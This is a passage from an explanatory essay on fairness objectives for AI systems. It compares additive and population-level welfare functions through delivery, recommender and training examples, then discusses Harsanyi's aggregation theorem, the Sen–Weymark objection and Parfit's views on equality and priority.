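When the number of policies is limited, new users can affect users who never share a policy with them. Suppose a carmaker can get two driving policies approved, and a passenger's loss is the square of the difference between the car's speed and the speed they prefer. Three passengers prefer 50, 52 and 60. The best pair of policies drives at 51 for the first two passengers and at 60 for the third. If two people who prefer 70 join, the best pair drives at 54 for the original three and at 70 for the newcomers. The passenger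 who prefers 50 now rides at 54 instead of 51, because the second policy now serves the newcomers and the passenger who prefers 60 has to share the first.

A recommender can face a similar limit because its content comes from independent creators. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with eight users and two creators, in which a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves, and three users lose the content they like. But one of the five is nearly indifferent between the two creators. Sending that user to the second creator is only slightly worse for that user and gives both creators four users, so both stay and the total benefit to users over time is larger.

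The nearly indifferent user's best treatment depends on how many people like the second creator. If a fourth fan joined, the creator would stay anyway, and the nearly indifferent user could go back to their favourite. The objective here is a plain sum of users' utilities. Boutilier and colleagues add that if none of the five users were close to indifferent, the sum would favour letting the second creator leave.

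### How a population-level objective changes users' weights

Under the plain sum, the other users can change the price of a van-hour or the group that shares a policy, but an extra unit of utility always counts for the same amount. A population-level objective can also change how much each user counts. Training shows this most directly. If W is the welfare function and θ the policy's adjustable numbers, the chain rule gives

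∇W = w₁∇u₁ + w₂∇u₂ + … + wₙ∇uₙ, where wᵢ = ∂W/∂uᵢ

Each ∇uᵢ is the direction to move θ to help user i. The weight wᵢ is how much welfare rises per unit of extra utility for user i, and it can depend on everyone's current utilities. In REINFORCE, the designer can multiply each user's return by wᵢ before summing the returns.

| Objective | Weight on user i | What determines the ratio of two users' weights |
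|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1 | Nothing: it is always 1 |
| Sum of f(uᵢ) | f′(uᵢ) | Those two users' utilities |
| Sum of logarithms | 1/uᵢ | Those two users' utilities |
| Nash welfare as a geometric mean, M | M/(n·uᵢ) | Those two users' utilities |
| Gini welfare | The weight of user i's rank | Both users' ranks among all users |
| Maximin | 1 for the worst off, 0 for the rest | Whether either user is the worst off |

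The two versions of Nash welfare show why the last column matters more than the middle one. In the geometric mean, M depends on every user, so a newcomer changes all the existing weights, but by the same factor. This affects the length of the training step and not the balance between existing users. In both versions, a user at 2 has four times the weight of a user at 8, whoever else is present.

Under Gini welfare, the balance itself can change. In the van problem, each customer's hours should now maximise wᵢuᵢ(hᵢ) − λhᵢ. Suppose the farm and the flats are the only customers, and the weights are 3/4 for the worse off and 1/4 for the better off. The farm gets 7.2 hours and the flats get 4.8, with utilities of 1.97 and 3.14. A shopkeeper who collects parcels in person then registers. The shopkeeper takes up no van time and has a utility of 2.3 whatever the vans do. The weights for three users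 are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so the farm now counts five times as much as the flats instead of three times. The farm's hours rise to 8.6 and the flats' fall to 3.4. The shopkeeper's utility lies between their new utilities of 2.15 and 2.46, as these weights require.

The shopkeeper has shifted about 1.4 hours a day from the flats to the farm without using any of the vans' time. Under the utilitarian sum, the split would have stayed at 4 and 8. An objective that adds the logarithms of the customers' utilities would also have left its own split unchanged, because it is separable.

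Siddique and colleagues trained policies this way. They also trained a network to predict each user's return, then ranked the users by those predictions and weighted each user's gradient by rank. In one test, a controller divided bandwidth among 16 computers in a simulated data centre. Each computer had half the weight of the next worse-served one, so the worst-served computer counted 32,768 times as much as the best-served. Bandwidth varied less between computers than with the standard versions of the two algorithms they had adapted.

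Weights that depend on current utilities can also make training unstable. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two users, two actions and a maximin objective. One action gives a reward of 1 to the first user, and the other gives a reward of 1 to the second. Policy iteration, a standard procedure, improves the current step while assuming that the old policy will apply from then on. If the old policy always helps the first user, that user will receive rewards later under that assumption, so the procedure helps the second user now. It then adopts "always help the second user" as its new policy and makes the opposite mistake in the next round. Unless the procedure discounts future rewards heavily, it switches between these two policies forever, although the best policy is to choose each action half the time.

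### The weighted sum behind a concave objective

Although a population-level objective and a weighted sum behave differently as the user set changes, they can agree on the best policy for any one user set. Let U be the set of all profiles of expected utilities that the system can produce. If the system can choose at random between two policies, it can produce every profile on the line between theirs, so U is convex. Let u* be the profile in U with the highest welfare, and suppose for now that W is smooth. Moving a short way from u* towards any other profile u in U cannot raise W, which means that

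w₁(u₁ − u₁*) + … + wₙ(uₙ − uₙ*) ≤ 0

where the weights are the derivatives of W at u*. Rearranging gives

w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ w₁u₁* + … + wₙuₙ*

The profile u* therefore also maximises an ordinary weighted sum. With two users, this means that a straight line touches U at u* and has all of U on one side. With more users, the line becomes a flat surface called a supporting hyperplane.

If W is concave, the converse also holds, so a profile that maximises the weighted sum given by its own derivatives has the highest welfare in all of U. Maximin and Gini welfare are concave but not smooth, since their derivatives jump when two users' utilities cross. Suitable weights still exist, but there may be a range of them. Under Gini welfare, for example, two users with equal utility can have weights in any ratio from 3:1 to 1:3. A small change in the user set may then leave the best policy unchanged.

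With only the farm and the flats, an ordinary weighted sum with fixed weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would give the same 7.2 and 4.8 hours, so no one could tell from the finished policy which objective had produced it. The two objectives would differ once the shopkeeper registered. Gini welfare would then act like a weighted sum with a ratio of 5:1, because its weights depend on the population, while the fixed weights would stay at 3:1. To imitate a population-level objective with a weighted sum, a designer would need to know the right weights in advance and revise them as people came and went.

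Even the right weights may not identify the best policy. In the example with two actions, the best policy under maximin mixes them equally, and the supporting weights are 1/2 and 1/2. With those weights, every mixture has the same weighted sum, including the policy that always helps the first user. If the first user's weight rises to 0.51, always helping that user becomes the only optimum. No pair of weights singles out the equal mixture, so the designer has to add a rule for breaking the tie. The same problem arose with the simulated taxi described earlier.

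Cousins and colleagues remove the tie by adding a third action that gives each user 2/3. Neither user would choose it alone, but it is better than the equal mixture, which gives each of them 1/2 on average. It is also the best choice under the plain sum, with a total of 4/3 against 1, and under any weighted sum in which the first user's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. They point out that if the two users took turns directing the system's exploration, each would concentrate on their own favourite action, and the system might never learn enough about the third.

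What one user has already received can also change the best treatment of another. In another example from Cousins and colleagues, the first user gets a head start before the system begins choosing between the original two actions. If the head start is worth 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, maximin requires the system to help the first user 44% of the time and the second 56%. Both then end up with 5. The plain sum ranks every mixture equally, with or without the head start.

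### Training on a sample of users

A service with millions of users cannot evaluate all of them at every training step, so it uses a random batch. This causes no systematic error for the utilitarian sum, because the expected average over a random batch equals the average over all users.

Maximin behaves differently because the minimum in a random sample of users can exceed the true minimum. If half the users have a utility of 1 and the other half 9, the true minimum is 1. In a random pair, both users have a utility of 9 a quarter of the time and at least one has a utility of 1 otherwise, so the expected minimum is 1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1 = 3.

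Training on the lower utility in each pair does optimise something, but it isn't maximin. Rank all n users from the top, and draw k of them at random, allowing repeats. The lowest user drawn is the one ranked i-th if all k draws fall within the top i but not all within the top i − 1. The probability of this is

(i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ

Apart from the rescaling by nᵏ, this is the formula for the Gini weights given earlier, with δ = k. A designer who maximises the average minimum of random pairs is therefore maximising Gini welfare with δ = 2 across the whole population. Larger batches bring the objective closer to maximin, but slowly if the worst-off users are rare. If 1% of users are at 1 and the rest are at 9, a batch of 32 includes none of the worst-off users 72% of the time, and its expected minimum is 6.8.

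For additive objectives, whether batch estimates are right on average depends on how the designer writes the formula. The sum of logarithms and the geometric mean rank policies identically, but when a program computes them batch by batch, only the sum of logarithms is right on average. In the half-and-half population, the geometric mean is 3, but the geometric mean of a random pair is 1, 3 or 9 and averages 4. The average logarithm of a random pair has no such bias.

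All this assumes that the utility of each user drawn is known. A different error arises if every group is present but the designers have to estimate each group's average utility from limited data. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) studies this case and notes that, in general, no unbiased estimator of welfare exists. The natural approach is to put the estimated averages into the welfare function. Suppose two groups both have a true utility of 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower estimate is then 4.5 on average. Noisy measurement makes the worst-off group look worse off than it is, whereas missing some users makes it look better off, so the designers of a service with both problems may not know whether their estimate is too high or too low.

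Cousins also proves bounds on the size of the error. If the designers know each group's utility to within some margin, true welfare lies between the welfare of all the lower limits and the welfare of all the upper limits. For example, if one group's utility is 4 ± 1 and another's is 9 ± 8, the lower of the two must be between 1 and 5. The bounds also show where more data would help. If two groups have utilities of about 1 and 10 and the objective is maximin, the designers should put nearly all their effort into measuring the first group, because the second affects the minimum only if its estimate is about 9 too high. Sampling both groups equally would waste data on the second group, even though it might seem fairer.

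Some objectives need much more data than others. In the axiomatic paper, Cousins gives an example using Nash welfare, the geometric mean across groups. The first group always gets 1, and the second gets 1 with a small probability q and 0 otherwise, so welfare is √q. If q is 0.01, welfare is 0.1, but there is a 37% chance that 100 observations of the second group will all be zeros, making the estimate 0. Distinguishing welfare of 0.1 from 0 with 95% confidence takes about 300 observations, while distinguishing a success rate of 0.1 from 0 takes about 30.

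With unequal group weights, no sample size is enough for every case. If the second group has a weight of 0.1, welfare is q to the power 0.1. When q is one in ten billion, welfare is still 0.1, but almost any feasible sample would contain only zeros.

Gini welfare and maximin don't have this problem, because an error of ε in every group's utility changes either of them by at most ε. Whether an objective is additive therefore has little to do with how hard it is to estimate. Nash welfare is hard to estimate near zero even though its ranking is additive, and Gini welfare is population-level but no harder to estimate than the groups' utilities.

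A stable formula still doesn't make up for having little data about a small group. Cousins trained classifiers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using power means of the losses of five racial groups. Raising p put more weight on the groups with the highest losses, which generally improved their results. Black people, who made up 9.6% of the data, benefited first, followed at higher values of p by Native Americans, who made up just under 1%. But the gap between training and test performance also widened, because the classifier increasingly depended on data from a few hundred people.

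### Measuring inequality in experiments

Companies often compare two versions of a service with an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users and compares the average results. Comparing averages can fail to detect a change in inequality. For example, if everyone has a utility of 5 under the first version, but half the users have 1 and half have 9 under the second, both averages are 5.

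The Atkinson index, a common measure of inequality, does differ between the two versions. It equals one minus the ratio of a power mean to the ordinary average. With the geometric mean as the power mean, the index is 0 for the first version and 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for the second. Cousins rearranges the definition to show that the power mean equals the average multiplied by one minus the index. Choosing the version with the higher power mean therefore accounts for both the average and the inequality.

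Testers can't work out the change in the index by averaging the effects on individual users. Raising one user from 4 to 5 reduces inequality if everyone else is at 9 and increases it if everyone else is at 1. They also can't combine results from separate regions. Suppose that under the first version, the north and the south each have one user at 4 and one at 6. Under the second, both northern users are at 3 and both southern users are at 7. Inequality disappears within each region, but the index for the whole population rises from 0.02 to 0.08.

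The testers therefore need the distribution across all users, though for some measures a short summary is enough. For this form of the Atkinson index, they need only the average utility and the average logarithm of utility under each version. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the median requires more information, because the percentiles of the whole population can't be calculated from the percentiles of separate groups.

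Ai and colleagues show how the same distinction affects the choice of a policy from past data. If the objective averages some function of each person's outcome, the designer can treat that function as the outcome and decide person by person, so Ai and colleagues call this extension of the ordinary average "only superficial". In one of their more difficult examples, hospitals choose which discharged patients should get extra care, aiming to reduce the burden of readmission among the worst-off patients, for instance the worst-off tenth. Whether a patient falls into that tenth depends on a threshold set by everyone's outcomes, and the policy changes that threshold. Once the threshold is known, the score is again an average over patients, so the threshold connects the patients much as the price of a van-hour connects the dispatcher's customers.

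They estimate the threshold and the policy together and prove a limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. On average, the shortfall is no larger than the error left by the best tradeoff between policies that are too simple and policies too complicated to choose among with the available data, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows. The proof requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both who got extra care in the past and how they fared.

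Their model also assumes that each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own care, and A/B tests usually assume the same about users. This assumption fails when users compete for a resource. Suppose a new version of a delivery app encourages people to order more often. If half the customers get it in a test, some of the van-hours for their extra orders are taken from the other half, so the new version looks better than it is. After the launch, everyone orders more, the price of a van-hour rises, and the gain measured in the test may disappear.

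## Arguments for and against adding up utilities

In the van example, using Gini welfare moved about 1.4 hours a day from the flats to the farm because a shopkeeper who never used the vans had registered. An additive objective would not have caused this shift. Philosophers and economists disagree about the moral question of whether this counts in favour of adding up utilities.

Utilitarians long assumed that the good of a group is the sum of the good of its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but never explained why. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a reason with his aggregation theorem.

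### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which give each possible outcome a probability. A delivery plan is a prospect, since nobody knows beforehand which roads will be blocked. For a fixed list of people, the theorem involves one ranking of prospects for each person, according to how good they are for that person, and one social ranking. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.
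- The social ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially. If it is also better for someone, it is better socially. This is the Pareto principle applied to prospects, or ex ante Pareto.

It follows that the social ranking orders prospects by the expected value of

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight aᵢ is positive.

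The axioms require a ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous. They also require independence, meaning that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of them is better. Any ranking that meets these conditions has a utility scale on which better prospects have higher expected utility. Economists call the numbers on this scale von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Only the scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

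Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can assign a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0 for each of them. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. An apple then has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose a strawberry likewise has utility 0.8 for Bob.

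The social scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Suppose that a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has social utility 0.4, and that a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob has 0.6. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's results vary, so by Pareto the social ranking must follow hers. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, so an apple for her and a coconut for Bob has social utility 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the same reasoning, Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8, so a strawberry for him and a coconut for Ann has social utility 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

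To find the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two ways of using a coin:

- Together: on heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- Apart: on heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

Under both arrangements, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. The arrangements are equally good for each of them, so by Pareto they are equally good socially. Apart has an expected social utility of half of 0.24 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.36. Together must have the same expected social utility. Tails contributes nothing, so the heads outcome, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, must be worth 0.72, which is the sum of 0.24 and 0.48.

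Utilities add up because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events do. The Pareto principle extends this addition from probabilities to people, because it makes a benefit to Ann and a benefit to Bob count the same whether a fair coin gives both on heads or one on heads and the other on tails.

### The weights and the list of people

A weighted sum can still be very unfair, because the premises allow a company to give one customer a weight of 100 and another a weight of 1. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also show, in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, that the result depends on the version of Pareto. If the principle covers only prospects that are equally good for everyone, some weights may be negative, so helping a person with a negative weight counts as making things worse. The stronger version above guarantees that positive weights exist, but other weights may also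 work. For example, if two readers of a news service have identical tastes and utilities, weights of 1 and 1 give the same totals as weights of 3 and −1.

Giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes sense only if levels of well-being can be compared between people, and it implies that the same utility function can be used for everyone.

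Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each person affected and who follows expected utility theory. Given the profiles (10, 0) and (4, 4), this observer expects a utility of 5 from the first and 4 from the second, so chooses the first. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but did not let the people behind it use probabilities. He argued that they would choose by maximin, which favours (4, 4).

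The aggregation theorem also takes the list of people as given. A company could apply it to its paying customers alone, although its constituency (everyone whose interests ought to count) might include people who live beside the depot and never order anything. When somebody joins the list, a new social ranking replaces the old one, and the theorem does not require existing users to keep their relative weights. So although the theorem rules out Gini welfare for any fixed list with enough variety in people's utilities, it does not by itself show that the balance between the farm and the flats should stay the same when someone joins.

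### Testing the premises

People's actual choices sometimes violate the axioms of expected utility theory. This is not a serious problem if the rankings describe what is good for people, since people can be wrong about that. Applying the axioms to the social ranking is more controversial. The economist Peter Diamond, for instance, objected that independence leaves no room for preferring a fair lottery between two people to just picking one of them. Continuity also rules out leximin.

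Egalitarians disagree with Harsanyi about the Pareto premise, though it looks harmless. Under Together, Ann and Bob either both get fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under Apart, one of them always does well while the other gets a coconut. Anyone who cares about inequality in outcomes has a reason to prefer Together. For example, if Ann's and Bob's scales are comparable and society averages the Gini welfare of each outcome, Together scores 0.325 and Apart scores 0.175, whereas the Pareto premise requires them to tie.

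Greaves mentions a related argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose a planner can give two people 4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each person expects 5 from the coin, so by Pareto the planner should toss it. But a planner who favours equality would choose (4, 4) over both (10, 0) and (0, 10). Such a planner knows in advance that they would choose (4, 4) if they knew how the coin would land, and it seems odd to choose the coin only because the winner is still unknown.

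This argument is as much a problem for supporters of Nash welfare as for supporters of Gini welfare, although Nash welfare is additive. Harsanyi's premises require a sum that is linear in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so anyone who wants to add up the logarithms of those utilities must also reject a premise. A utilitarian has no difficulty with the coin, since 10 is more than 8.

A different problem arises when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose two shopkeepers can share a licence, which gives them 6 each, or compete for it, which gives the winner 10 and the loser 0. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 9 and prefers to compete. The Pareto principle would then favour competing, though one of them must be badly mistaken and the total will fall from 12 to 10. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that people have authority over their own tastes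 but not over the facts. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities, but designers cannot assume this if they rely on users' own judgements of risk.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

The utilities in Harsanyi's sum come from rankings of gambles, and his premises don't connect them with amounts of well-being. Suppose that well-being runs from 0 to 100, and that a coin toss between 0 and 100 is as good for a person as 25 for certain. The square root of well-being fits this ranking, because 25 then has a utility of 5, halfway between 0 and 10. If two people have this utility function and equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 whether their well-being is (25, 25) or (100, 0), so it ranks the two cases equally. But total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so a utilitarian should prefer the second.

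The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s. As Fleurbaey and Mongin quote him, the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare. John Weymark added that even the linear form of the sum is a convention. Expected utility is a convenient way to represent a ranking, but any increasing transformation of it represents the same ranking, and the social score may not be linear in the transformed numbers.

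Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that the objective would still be additively separable. The objection therefore applies to the step from an additive objective to the plain sum of well-being, not to additivity itself. In the square-root example, Harsanyi's premises support a prioritarian objective.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links two seemingly separate questions: how much risk is good for a person and how much inequality is acceptable between people. If maximising expected well-being is best for each person, society should maximise total well-being. If some degree of caution is better for each person, society should give the same degree of priority to the worse off.

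Harsanyi denied that there was a gap. He replied that Sen was proposing to maximise a sum of people's utilities while refusing to call them measures of welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that this reply missed Sen's point, but she defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. Similarly, calling one box "twice the size" of another does not specify whether the comparison is of height or volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make well-being precise.

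Other ways of measuring well-being can give different answers. Health economists use a version of the time trade-off method. Suppose ten years with a painful illness are as good for a patient as five years in full health. If full health has a value of 1 and death has a value of 0, life with the illness has a value of 0.5. But if living with the illness for certain is as good for the same patient as a treatment with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, a scale based on gambles gives life with the illness a value of 0.8. Even if Greaves is right that neither number is the true one, a hospital that wants to add up its patients' well-being has to choose between them, and the choice affects how much a cure is worth.

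Fleurbaey and Mongin try to prove that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure well-being. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured without using gambles. They then assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. Total well-being and a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities now both represent the ranking of riskless outcomes. If people's levels of well-being can vary independently, the two sums can always give the same ranking only if each person's well-being is itself a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Any observer who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

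A prioritarian could use the same proof, however. If they rank outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, and assume that this ranking extends to gambles, they can derive that the square roots are the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The two starting points cannot both be right about the same people, and choosing between them again requires a view about how much risk is good for a person.

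Bernoulli's hypothesis, which would vindicate utilitarianism, holds that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has higher expected well-being. It implies that a coin toss between a well-being of 0 and 100 is as good as 50 for certain, which many people would doubt. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the hypothesis indirectly. Together with the principle of impartiality, Harsanyi's premises imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality is then the least arbitrary candidate. This support is fairly weak, since it is hard to believe that one attitude to risk suits everyone. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still did not think that it rescued Harsanyi's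 conclusion.

The same gap appears when AI researchers rely on the theorem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine many people's preferences in one model, and they cite Harsanyi to justify considering only weighted sums of utilities. Their model infers utilities from choices between pairs of options, assuming that a person chooses more predictably when the difference in utility is larger. Harsanyi's theorem applies only to utility scales based on gambles, which need not match a scale based on how predictable someone's choices are. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise the sum while limiting harm to any individual, so their method does not depend on the sum alone.

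### Should the long dead affect a choice?

Separability can also be defended more directly, without appealing to gambles. The economist Marcus Fleming argued in 1952 that separability lets people ignore what they do not know about parts of the world they cannot affect. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that his examples were present-day Martians and people in the far future.

The "Egyptology" objection, which philosophers often use, was originally a criticism of average utilitarianism, under which the value of having a child can depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Gini welfare faces a similar objection even when the number of people is fixed. In the earlier example, the choice between options A and B depended on whether an unaffected third user had 5 or 1. If that third person was a farmer in ancient Egypt, a company would need to know how well off he was before planning its deliveries.

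The problem does not disappear when the list includes everyone who has ever lived. In a large population, the standard Gini weights are roughly proportional to the share of people who are better off. Suppose that 1% of all people are better off than one customer and 2% are better off than another, so the second customer's weight is twice the first's. If historians then discovered that a further 8% of people had lived better than both customers, the shares would become 9% and 10%, and the second customer would count only about 1.1 times as much as the first. It is hard to see why this discovery should change who gets a parcel. (Tarsney and Thomas show that many non-additive rankings behave almost additively when the unaffected population is large enough, which may make such cases less important in practice.)

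Fleming's point about ignorance does not settle the matter, because a fact can be relevant even if nobody can discover it. The Egyptian case is more persuasive because, even if the company knew exactly how the farmer on the Nile had lived, that information would still seem irrelevant to a decision about other people.

### Equality as a relation between people

Egalitarians can reply that separability assumes what it is supposed to prove. Inequality is a relation between people, so it cannot be assessed by looking at each person separately. If inequality matters in itself, a change that affects only some people can be better or worse depending on how well off the others are.

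An additive objective can account for part of the concern about inequality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi and Fleming both counted people as affected if a change in their relative position mattered to their well-being, even if their own income stayed the same. A sum of utilities can therefore include envy, humiliation and loss of influence, but not the idea that inequality would be bad even if it had none of these effects.

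Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes two forms of egalitarianism. Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself. Deontic egalitarians object to it for another moral reason, usually that it is unjust for someone to produce it or leave it in place. Parfit thinks that the telic view naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so that it is bad if Inca peasants or Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are today. A telic egalitarian may therefore accept that the long dead are relevant and treat the need to find out how well off they were as a practical difficulty.

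Limiting the view to people in contact with each other would avoid this result. Parfit finds that limit suspicious, because inequality also has its usual bad effects among people in contact. Someone who objects to inequality only among such people may really be objecting to those effects.

Few egalitarians care only about equality. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 150, half the people at 199 and half at 200, and half at 101 and half at 200. Someone who valued only equality would rank the first outcome highest, and a utilitarian would rank it lowest. Parfit expects most people who value both equality and utility to rank it in the middle. Gini welfare also ranks the first outcome in the middle, since it scores the three at 150, 199.25 and 125.75, so it is a natural objective for egalitarians who value both. The parameter δ sets how much equality counts, but Parfit argues that there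 is no principled way to decide the balance.

### Priority without comparison

Parfit proposes that many people who think they value equality are really concerned about those who are badly off. He discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would help the disabled child, while moving to the suburbs would give the healthy child a larger benefit. Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the disabled child and describes this as an egalitarian judgement. Parfit asks whether it would be just as urgent if the disabled child had no healthier sibling. If it would, the inequality between the children does not explain the urgency.

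What Parfit calls the Priority View is the claim that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compares them to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe because of the altitude, not because other people are lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of their own level of well-being, and it would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

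This is the prioritarianism described earlier, a concave sum that favours the worse off. It keeps separability, so the ancient Egyptians' utilities don't affect the comparison. The concave function is separate from diminishing returns from resources. In the van example, the farm's utility was the logarithm of its hours because each extra hour helped the farm less, and a utilitarian would take that into account too. A prioritarian also gives less weight to each extra unit of utility as a person's utility rises.

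Parfit's example of a divided world shows how priority for the worse off can replace equality as a reason to prefer an even distribution. Two halves of humanity live on separate continents and neither knows the other exists, so inequality between them has no social effects. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. Someone who still prefers the second version might believe that inequality is bad in itself, or might instead give priority to the people at 100. The table lists the unequal version's score under each objective, written as an average. The equal version scores 140 under all of them.

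| Objective | Score of the unequal version | Better version | Position that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum, as an average | 150 | Unequal | Harsanyi's premises, with impartiality and Bernoulli's hypothesis |
| Nash welfare | 141.4 | Unequal, narrowly | Priority View, moderate |
| Harmonic mean | 133.3 | Equal | Priority View, stronger |
| Gini welfare | 125 | Equal | Egalitarianism that also values utility |
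| Maximin | 100 | Equal | Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance |

The harmonic mean and Gini welfare both rank the equal version higher, so preferring it does not show whether someone values equality or priority for the worse off.

One drawback of the Priority View is that it depends on absolute levels of utility, so it needs a scale with a meaningful zero. For example, the harmonic mean favours utilities of (3, 6) over (2, 10), but adding 100 to every utility reverses the ranking. Gini welfare ranks the two profiles the same way before and after the change. Zero is clear enough for a quantity such as parcels delivered, but no level on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5 obviously corresponds to a life with no well-being.

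### Levelling down

Parfit's main objection to telic egalitarianism concerns cases in which equality increases only because some people lose. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be good in at least one way. Suppose some people are blind, and a disaster blinds everyone else. Inequality in sight disappears, but nobody benefits. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that this is good in any way.

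A prioritarian has no reason to welcome a disaster that lowers some people's utility and raises nobody's. Egalitarians who value utility as well as equality can agree that it makes things worse overall. Gini welfare likewise falls from 4.75 to 3 if two users' utilities go from (3, 10) to (3, 3).

Parfit (2012) argues that this answer is not enough, because a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better even when its verdicts are right. That is a fair criticism of a theory, but a weaker one of an objective, which only has to rank outcomes. We also can't infer a designer's reasons from the formula. Nash welfare, for example, can be computed from average utility and the Atkinson index, which measures inequality. When the two users' utilities go from (3, 10) to (3, 3), the index falls from 0.16 to 0, which looks like an improvement in equality, but a prioritarian can use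 Nash welfare without valuing equality at all.

Some egalitarians accept the conclusion that Parfit finds incredible. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who says that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is. Temkin adds that it would not be better to blind everybody, because equality is not all that matters. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. It relies largely on the idea that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. People who believe in desert often reject this idea. They may think it is in one way good that a murderer does not live in luxury, even if this helps nobody.

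A deontic egalitarian can avoid the objection. If inequality is wrong only because of how someone produced it or failed to correct it, a disaster that levels people down does not make things better in any respect. But the deontic view gives less reason to object to inequalities that nobody caused. In the divided world, neither continent has wronged the other, so a deontic egalitarian cannot object to the gap between them.

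This limit matters less for a company deciding how to share out its vans, because the company does produce the distribution. A deontic egalitarian could ask it to maximise Gini welfare across its own customers and leave out the Incas and Egyptians. But the shopkeeper who collects parcels in person is also a registered customer, and the egalitarian would still have to explain to the residents of the flats why they should lose more than an hour of deliveries a day because of that registration.

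## Fairness in expectation and fairness in the outcome

A policy's utility profile varies from run to run, so designers who use a welfare function must decide whether to average over chance before or after applying it. They can average each user's utility first and then apply the welfare function to the averages, which gives the welfare of expected utilities, W(E[u]), where E stands for the average over chance. Or they can apply the welfare function to the outcome of each run and then average the scores, which gives expected welfare, E[W(u)].

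For the utilitarian sum, it makes no difference whether we take expectations before or after combining users' utilities, since E[u₁ + u₂] = E[u₁] + E[u₂]. For other objectives, the order can change which policy is best. Fan and colleagues give an example with two users. One policy tosses a fair coin and produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Another gives both users 0.5 − ε for certain, for a small ε. Each user expects 0.5 from the coin, so the Nash welfare of expected utilities is 0.5, slightly more than the sure option's 0.5 − ε. But one user always gets nothing from the coin, so its expected Nash welfare is 0, far below the sure option's 0.5 − ε.

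By Jensen's inequality, if W is concave, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected utilities. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and balanced only on average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view, that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness when the welfare function is nonlinear, but they give little argument for this. The disagreement is partly moral and is older than reinforcement learning.

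### Is it fair to toss a coin?

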